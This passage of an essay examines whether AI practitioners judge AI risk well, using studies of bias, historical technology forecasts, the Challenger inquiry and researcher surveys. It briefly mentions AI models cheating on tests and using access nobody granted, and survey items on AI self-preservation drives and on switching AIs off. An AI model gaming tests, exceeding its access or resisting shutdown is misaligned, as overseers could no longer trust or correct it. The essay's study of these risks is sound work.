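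Later research makes the aversion look weaker and more dependent on circumstances. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output even slightly. Engineers can usually change their systems extensively, which may make them more forgiving than the study's volunteers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found only a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the subject and with what researchers called the system, and it was changing quickly. MIT Sloan describes a separate analysis of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI to humans when they thought it was more capable and the task needed no personal touch.

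How harshly people judge an algorithm's mistake, compared with a human's, also depends on which they think normally does the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told participants that either a human officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. Participants rated the seriousness of the mistake and their concern about it on a scale from 1 to 6. When they believed that humans normally did the job, they rated the algorithm's mistake 5.01 and the human's 4.23. When they believed that algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. If this carries over to software, where AI now writes much of the code at leading companies, programmers may be growing less harsh about AI's mistakes for reasons unrelated to how many it makes.

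### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People also misjudge AI by assuming that what is hard for them is hard for it, which was Brooks's point about the somersault. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tested whether people reason this way about ChatGPT, using maths problems on which its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its answers, even after many observations. Raphaël Raux, a co-author of the paper, told Zaino in *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people overreact to both "hard successes and easy mistakes".

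*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. This expectation could divide practitioners, leading some to think a model is harmless because it can't order lunch and others to think a model can do anything because it proved a theorem. Publicity may strengthen the second reaction. The essay *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* argues that companies, journalists and users all share the most astonishing results, so public belief reflects a model's best output instead of its usual one.

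Other experiments suggest that people are more cautious than this. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and then estimated the model's chance of getting another right. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change the estimate. When people did generalise, though, they became overconfident about the largest models, and this overconfidence mattered most where mistakes had serious consequences.

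Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people react more strongly to AI errors on easy tasks in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In a questionnaire, however, participants expected AI to be slightly less useful after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones.

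The number of errors mattered more, but bids fell less than the tool's expected value did. Average bids fell 6 cents, from 27 after one error to 21 after five. A tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents on such a task, and one that works half the time is worth 25, so a drop of about 20 cents would have been justified. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have doubted their ability to do it. Still, it gives no sign that they were overreacting to the errors.

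### Taking fluent talk for a mind

Unlike a statistical model of business students, a program that converses can tempt people to credit it with understanding or feelings because of how it talks. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in 1966. ELIZA's best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

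People attribute minds even to things that cannot hold a conversation. *Beavers, Brains & Chat Bots* (2024) describes a classic experiment in which 34 people watched a short film of moving geometric shapes. All but one described it as a story about characters with intentions.

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing Google's conversational language model, LaMDA, to see whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory speech. In conversations about religion and other subjects, the model's replies described it as a person with rights and feelings, and Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient. He went public in June 2022, telling The Washington Post, "I know a person when I talk to it." Google said that its ethicists and technical staff had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and later dismissed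 him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

Lemoine had the kind of experience that defenders of hands-on experience ask for. He had long conversations with a strong model that the public could not use, and his job involved looking for its faults. But he had no observation that would have been less likely if he were wrong. LaMDA had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly talk about their feelings. It would probably have produced similar sentences about fear and loneliness whether or not it had any experiences, so the likelihood ratio of those sentences was close to 1. Talking to LaMDA was therefore a poor way to find out whether it felt anything, though this does not prove that it felt nothing.

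The ELIZA effect may account for some of the alarm among close users, but it explains much less of the alarm people feel because a model proved a theorem or got into another company's computers. Those events would have happened however the model described them.

### Telling bias from knowledge

All these explanations are easy to apply to people one disagrees with. They are more useful if they predict something one would not expect from practitioners with real tacit knowledge.

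| Mechanism | If it drives practitioners' views | If knowledge drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Estimates of failure follow the most memorable incidents | Estimates follow the rate in the logs |
| Small samples | People who have never seen a rare failure put its chance near zero, and people who have seen one put it too high | Both groups allow for luck and give similar estimates |
| Recency | Views of long-run risk jump with each new model and then drift back | Views of current models change quickly, and long-run views change less |
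| Algorithm aversion | Visible errors cost a system more trust than its record warrants | Trust follows the record, compared with the alternative |
| ELIZA effect | A more personal style raises worry even when ability stays the same | Worry follows what the model does |

A swing of opinion is hard to interpret on its own, because sensible people also change their minds when a better model arrives. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reversed his view of coding agents within a few months, which could have been a recency effect or a correct response to better agents. If people regularly become too alarmed after a strong release and calm down before the next, they are giving new evidence too much weight. They are giving it too little if new models surprise them in the same direction every time, as Stephanie Chan of Google said had happened to her.

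An AI company could run this test with little effort by asking its staff the same questions about long-run risk before a release, a week after it, and six months later. It could also ask them to estimate how often the model fails in a particular way and compare their estimates with the failure rate in its logs.

The experiments above, including those from 2025 and 2026, mostly tested students, online workers and members of the public, and none set out to test AI practitioners. Wen and colleagues did test AI researchers in 2025, but on how well they could predict which research ideas would work, not on whether memorable events swayed them. Expertise may not protect people from being misled. Hertwig and Wulff argue that both experts and laypeople learn about risk from descriptions and experience. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject relied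 less on a formula and made worse predictions as a result. But those experts were not judging systems they had built, and an engineer who knows why a model failed may draw a better lesson from it than a volunteer who sees only a wrong number.

AI researchers have had little encouragement to study their own biases. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* describes an example from 2018, when its writer drafted an overview for a research agenda on AI and human survival. The overview covered well-replicated biases likely to impair judgments of AI risk. A prospective co-author asked to remove it, worried that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science.

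## Engineers' judgments of flight, fission, missiles and the Space Shuttle

Experiments on memory and bias mostly tested volunteers. The history of older technologies offers only a few cases, but they involve people who knew the work intimately, and we know the outcomes. In three famous cases, Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi each doubted something that he or others achieved within a decade. Yudkowsky relies on these cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, but the popular versions of all three are inaccurate.

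### Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright said in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur told the story in Paris on 5 November 1908, in a speech accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France, and *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces the passage. The evidence is therefore his memory, seven years later, of a private remark. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, points out that Wilbur may have embellished the story, or may have spoken in 1901 out of frustration and not as a serious forecast.

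Wilbur had reason to be frustrated. That summer the brothers had tested a new glider at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Its wings gave much less lift than they had expected from the published tables, and it did not turn reliably. They lacked trustworthy measurements of how air acts on a wing, so in the autumn they built a small wind tunnel and made their own. If Wilbur did say "50 years" after that season, he was judging the whole problem by his latest failure, a few months before he learned how quickly that failure could be fixed.

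Wilbur kept making predictions, although he also told his Paris audience that the shock of being so wrong had made him stop. On 1 January of that year, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an engineer who had long encouraged the brothers, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He enjoyed pointing out that French enthusiasts had failed to surpass the Wrights within three months, as they had said they would two years earlier. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Whether this refuted Wilbur is arguable, since the Wrights had flown 24 miles in 1905.

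### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in September 1933. According to the Times report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called the process a very inefficient way of producing energy and said that anyone who looked to it for power was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes another version, in which he limited the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Newspapers soon dropped such limits. Two days after the speech, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

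Rutherford's laboratory had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about that method. But James Chadwick had found the neutron in the same laboratory in 1932, and because it has no electric charge, a nucleus does not repel it. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release further neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the reaction would keep itself going. In 1933 nobody knew of a nucleus that would do this.

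Rutherford may not have meant his moonshine remark. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy. In 1916 Rutherford had said publicly that he hoped nobody would release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. But Badash and colleagues quote him assuring an old friend that atomic disintegration need not alarm anyone and that he slept "quite soundly at nights". He had no public to mislead in that private remark, though he made it well before 1933. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark shows that an expert's public statement can differ from his real opinion, and it is little evidence of how well Rutherford could forecast.

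### Fermi's ten per cent

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in London in the autumn of 1933, partly because Rutherford's confidence had annoyed him. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing one element after another without finding any that would sustain the reaction. He gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium. Popular accounts such as *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* skip the more than five years between Szilard's idea and Fermi's dismissal of it.

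Szilard saw at once that the fragments should release neutrons. Fermi, then at Columbia University in New York, had independently had the same idea. Szilard asked him, through their colleague Isidor Rabi, to keep the matter secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons, which could make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was hardly remote "if it means that we may die of it".

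Fermi expressed these doubts in late January or early February 1939, when nobody had yet looked for the neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and found them with Walter Zinn in a single afternoon on 3 March. Despite his doubts, Fermi had been setting up his own experiment to check. Over the next few months, he and Szilard both came to believe that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek showed them their mistake. Within half a year, Fermi had been too doubtful about the neutrons and then too hopeful about using water. The reactor he started in December 1942 used graphite instead.

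Fermi's 10% may not have been a bad forecast. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and Aird says that judging Fermi's accuracy would require many more of his predictions. A commenter on the same essay replied that even if 10% was reasonable, it shows how little of the necessary information existed four years before the reactor ran. The commenter's point is more useful for AI, because familiarity with uranium could not have replaced the afternoon's experiment.

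The conversation, which Szilard recounted on tape many years later, also shows why it helps to ask for a number, since most people would take "remote" to mean much less than 10%. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Szilard thought their real disagreement was about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. People who agree about the odds and know the work equally well can still disagree about what being conservative means.

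### Forecasts that nobody quotes

People remember all three stories because the forecasts were wrong. In April 1914 Rutherford told an American audience that the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's latest novel did not then look at all promising. His assessment held for almost 25 years, but hardly anyone remembers it.

Aird notes that the philosopher Toby Ord, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell used the same small set of cases to make similar points. If experts had made 1,000 forecasts that some technology was decades away, and 990 were right, a writer looking for failures could still choose from ten. A few good examples are almost as likely to exist if experts are usually right as if they are usually wrong, so their existence is weak evidence for either view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Yudkowsky accepts that some people who said "decades" were right.

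Hand-picked cases are stronger evidence if they come from a short list. One commenter on Aird's essay reasoned that if flight and nuclear weapons are both among the 100 most important technologies, then at least 2% of such technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. This is enough to show that nobody can be certain AI won't do the same, but it doesn't show how long an invention typically takes to arrive after an expert says it is decades away.

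Close contact with radioactivity did not make everyone cautious either. Frederick Soddy had worked beside Rutherford in Montreal on the experiments that revealed how much energy atoms hold. Badash and colleagues report that he became convinced people would one day harness that energy, and that he warned of its use in war. He and Rutherford had much the same experience, so something else must explain their disagreement. Other enthusiasts were premature, such as the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton, who wondered in 1900 whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles.

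### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Estimates of danger are a fairer test than these forecasts, because engineers can have far more relevant evidence about a machine that already exists. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

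The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. That record fits the engineers' estimate far better than the managers'. If every flight had carried a risk of 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure, it would have been less than one in a million.

Hands-on experience was only part of the reason. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, based one of the best-supported estimates on a count of past failures. He had to decide whether the Shuttle needed explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. Of nearly 2,900 flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for the early mistakes of new designs brought this to perhaps 1 in 50, and great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that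 the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines don't divide neatly between engineers and managers either.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
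| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The builders thought the engines were more than 30 times safer than NASA's own engineers did. Feynman (1987) later described collecting some of these opinions by asking three Marshall engineers and their manager to write down separately the probability of engine failure. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, slightly different from the figure in the appendix. The manager wrote that it could not be quantified, then said he was 100% confident in the engine when pressed, and then subtracted 1 in 100,000. Writing the answers separately kept the engineers from copying one another or their boss, but there were only three of them, and Challenger had already exploded, which may have made them more pessimistic.

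Some of the worry about the engines may have been excessive. No engine failure ever destroyed a Shuttle, although NASA kept improving the engines after 1986. Feynman heard that the people who worked on the engines had kept their fingers crossed at every launch, and that when they saw Challenger explode, they were all sure the engines had caused it. The cause was a failed seal in one of the booster rockets. The engine workers knew the engines' faults best, so they thought of the engines first, as the availability heuristic would predict.

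He found no such gap among the engineers and managers responsible for the Shuttle's flight software, who communicated well and kept to their standards. Elsewhere, he suspected that the gap arose because NASA, when seeking money from Congress, had exaggerated how cheaply and how often the Shuttle could fly, so its leaders preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better. He called this only a theory and said that many people had told him it was wrong. If it is right, managers' distance from the work mattered partly because it let them avoid unwelcome information.

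### Faults that people had survived

Two rubber rings sealed each joint between sections of the Shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but on several earlier flights it had burned partway into a ring. Officials noted that the worst damage went only a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, and said the design of such a bridge has failed even if the bridge is still standing. He found that NASA had also loosened its standard for the engines. Cracks in a turbine blade had once counted as failures, but NASA later counted only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

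A run of successes is weak evidence of safety when the danger is rare. The Shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the Challenger accident. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance was almost 100%. The flight record therefore favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to 1, and the burned O-rings were direct evidence against it.

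The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying because cold would stiffen the rings, and their managers overruled them. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), found that engineers and managers had together accepted earlier damage to the rings. Inspecting the rings had first alerted them to the danger, but each time a Shuttle came back with a burned ring, they analysed it, found reasons to think it tolerable, and treated that amount of damage as normal from then on. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved mostly followed their organisation's rules and thought they were being careful.

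Experiments suggest how this can happen. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They argue that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when their estimate of the odds has not changed. In one experiment, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. The groups saw the same failure data, but only one also received a paragraph about earlier near misses.

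Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported the results in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. Participants learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe storm and a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure if the rover drove through one. Three quarters of those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups said they knew the risk was 40%, but the first group was more comfortable with it.

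Someone who had survived several storms could reasonably doubt the 40%, so driving was not necessarily foolish. The result is troubling because people took the larger risk without saying that they had lowered their estimate. Schneier's (2015) *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* reproduces the summary of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Those who see it as a disaster that did not happen take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened can become more careful. The researchers found this pattern among people with different levels of real expertise, in settings that included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

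### The certainty trough

For his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he describes a curve with a dip in the middle, which he calls the certainty trough. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, falls among those who use it and are committed to the programme, and rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or support a rival technology. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that the people who know a technology best trust it most and that ignorant outsiders fear it.

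| Position | Who stood there in the missile case | Why they were more or less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the knowledge | Engineers who designed and tested guidance systems | They knew how much judgment and guesswork lay behind the published figures |
| Committed users | Programme managers, officers and officials | They received the figures without the arguments behind them, and their plans relied on them |
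| Critics and rivals | Supporters of bombers, and opponents of new missiles | They had reasons to look for weaknesses and no loyalty to the programme |

Wartime missile accuracy was open to considerable doubt because nobody could test it directly. Test missiles flew across the Pacific, but missiles fired in a war would have flown over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union, so any figure for wartime accuracy was inferred from flights along other routes. An engineer who had helped make that inference knew which assumptions were shaky, but an official who read the figure in a briefing might not even know that it was inferred.

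MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on several pieces of research, and it does not measure how far certainty falls. Uncertainty is high at both ends of the curve, but for different reasons. Engineers may doubt a weapon because of what they know about it, while rivals may doubt it because they want a different one.

The Shuttle figures only partly fit the trough. As it predicts, NASA's managers were very confident in a machine whose details others handled. The independent adviser was much less confident. But the engineers who built the engines were far more confident than the NASA engineers who oversaw them. Engineers can also be loyal to what they build, and knowing its weaknesses does not always outweigh that loyalty.

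### What carries over to AI

The most direct lesson for AI developers is that a fault may alarm people less the next time if it did no serious harm the first time. For example, a company might find its models cheating on tests, or using access that nobody gave them, then fix what it finds and carry on. Anthropic responded better to the errors behind Mythos Preview than NASA did to the burned O-rings, because it stated in advance that its standard should tighten. Anthropic will be tested on this when it has a stronger model ready and a competitor is about to release one.

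An AI company could also easily use Feynman's method of questioning. It could ask the engineers who work on a safeguard to write down separately how likely it is to fail in the next year, then ask their managers the same question. A large gap would show that information was not reaching the managers, though it would not prove the engineers right.

The numbers from these cases do not carry over to AI. Shuttle engineers were judging a fixed design with known faults, and Ullian could look up thousands of earlier rockets. An engineer who estimates how often a deployed agent will delete the wrong file is in a similar position. Someone asked whether AI will kill everyone within a decade is judging systems that nobody has built, with no earlier cases to count. That person's position is closer to Fermi's before anyone had looked for the neutrons, except that no single short experiment will settle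 the question.

Doubt about a technology can also support different conclusions. On the Shuttle, an engineer who doubted that the machine would work had reason to fear for the crew. Doubt that AI works reassures Ng but alarms people who see agencies relying on it. In the missile debate, people used the same uncertainty about accuracy to argue for bombers, for larger warheads and for cancelling the MX missile, as Loukissas (2006) notes in *Reading Response*, a commentary on MacKenzie's book. Even if AI engineers turn out to be less certain than their managers, as the curve suggests, a listener would still have to ask what they are uncertain about. An engineer who doubts that a model can do the work could hold the opposite view of the danger from one who doubts that anyone can control it, though both would count as uncertain insiders.

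## Whether people closer to AI are more or less worried

Surveys of researchers show no single pattern, because people can be close to AI in several ways. Academic and industry researchers have given the same typical estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. AI safety researchers worry far more than other specialists, while company employees are more likely than academics to think the public worries too much. Among ordinary users, those who use AI most frequently seem to see less risk. Any of these patterns could come from what people learn by working with AI, or from the kind of people who choose that work.

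### Two large surveys

In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues emailed about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, offering each $50 to take part. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers worded the question about extinction in three ways and gave each version to a different random group.

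| What respondents estimated the probability of | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The median probability of extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI overall, though it should be no higher, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a particular danger may have made it easier to imagine. The median was 5% for researchers in both academia and industry, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build frontier models.

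Some of the people Grace invited objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, who had co-written the 2015 warning about autonomous systems without careful oversight, declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the email, as she usually does with strangers' requests for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people with fewer emails to answer. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey of whether most researchers consider the risk a concern.

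If many people declined for Dietterich's reason, the results overstate how worried researchers are. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. In the most extreme case, where everyone who did not respond would have given a figure below 10%, the true share would be 6% to 8%. Grace's team had kept the invitation vague to avoid this problem, and they looked for signs of it but found none that would change the results much.

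*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), let researchers name their own worries. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted online, and collected the answers in June and July 2024, almost two years before publication. About 7.6% of those invited started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

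Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk, the team's category for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

The team counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, at 4.0%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". One answer could go in up to three categories, so the two groups together make up at most 7.4%.

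### How both answers can be honest

The UCL figure of 3% is a share of people, while Grace's 5% is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but 97 of them worry more about something they can already see, such as fake news. If they all answered truthfully, 3% would name extinction in answer to UCL's question, and their median answer to Grace's would be 5%.

Grace's own survey shows a similar combination. Her team asked about 11 possible problems over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any problem listed. A researcher can be this concerned about false information and also see a real chance of extinction.

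People may rank a 5% chance of extinction below fake news because they often worry most about what is near, or what they might be able to do something about. If they ranked dangers by expected deaths, they would probably put extinction first, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. They may also not be very sure of the 5% figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Even inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

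UCL's question has the opposite weakness because it records only a person's greatest worry. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could give the same answer as someone who puts it at 20% but worries more about war. The 3% therefore doesn't measure the share of researchers who take extinction seriously, and the 5% doesn't prove that the typical researcher is frightened.

Risk estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025 they estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk within five years, assuming nobody took extra precautions. The highest figure among the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.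 Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A software failure could cost that much without killing anyone, so the 21.5% can't be compared with Grace's 5%.

In 2023, about 35% of Grace's respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have moved, but the size of the shift is uncertain because the 2023 question covered AI progress in general and the newer one covered frontier development.

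### Differences between jobs

Severin Field compared specialists by occupation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

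| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
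| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out on almost every line, but there appear to have been only seven of them, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. One person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would move the average by more than half a point. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. The industry column appears to represent 14 people, too few to show whether they differed from academics.

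The answers also show that the word "concerned" can cover different views of the danger. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently agree with both if they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

Field also tested respondents' familiarity with ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AIs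 off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about the empirical side of machine learning.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. The evidence is modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking people overstate the risks, so differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The few safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were worried, may have produced part of the correlation. Someone can also reject an argument without knowing its technical name.

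In an experiment within the survey, respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If people were sceptical mainly because they did not know the arguments, reading one should have had more effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

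Field based the nine statements on 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers. Gates interviewed 97 people in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and 92 of them had submitted papers to leading conferences. About three quarters thought people would eventually build AGI, and 22% thought people never would. The most common reason for "never" was that the person could not see it happening from current progress in AI, which extends the engineer's inference from today's failures to all future systems.

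Of 30 people who said at some point that AGI would not happen, nine went on to estimate when it might, so some held that view loosely. Five or six months later, 51% of those Gates contacted again said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A long conversation may therefore persuade people more than a short passage does. But these people were describing their own beliefs to the project that had interviewed them, and some may have said this out of politeness.

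### Employment, use and access

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that in AI "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. This is one side of MacKenzie's certainty trough. The survey did not measure closeness in a way that could test the claim. The team asked how much each person's job involved AI, but compared worries by gender, employer and general attitudes instead.

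The UCL survey's comparison of researchers with the public in some ways suggests the reverse, that people further from AI are less enthusiastic about it. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The public's doubts fit MacKenzie's curve, but the UCL survey did not identify the confident group in the middle of that curve.

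It is unclear whether company employees are that group. They were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI, and also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% to 4%). Someone who spends the day fixing a product and knows its limits might give both answers, but so might someone who resents criticism of the industry that pays them. Karanam found no difference between academia and industry on existential risk itself.

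The amount of time someone spends using AI is a more direct measure. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites earlier research in which more frequent users of generative AI trusted it more and saw less risk. Using AI may reassure people, but the same pattern could appear if people who already distrust it use it less. These were also general users, most of whom have probably never trained a model or looked through its logs.

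People with access to unreleased models seem to lean the other way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviews were mostly about AI taking over AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

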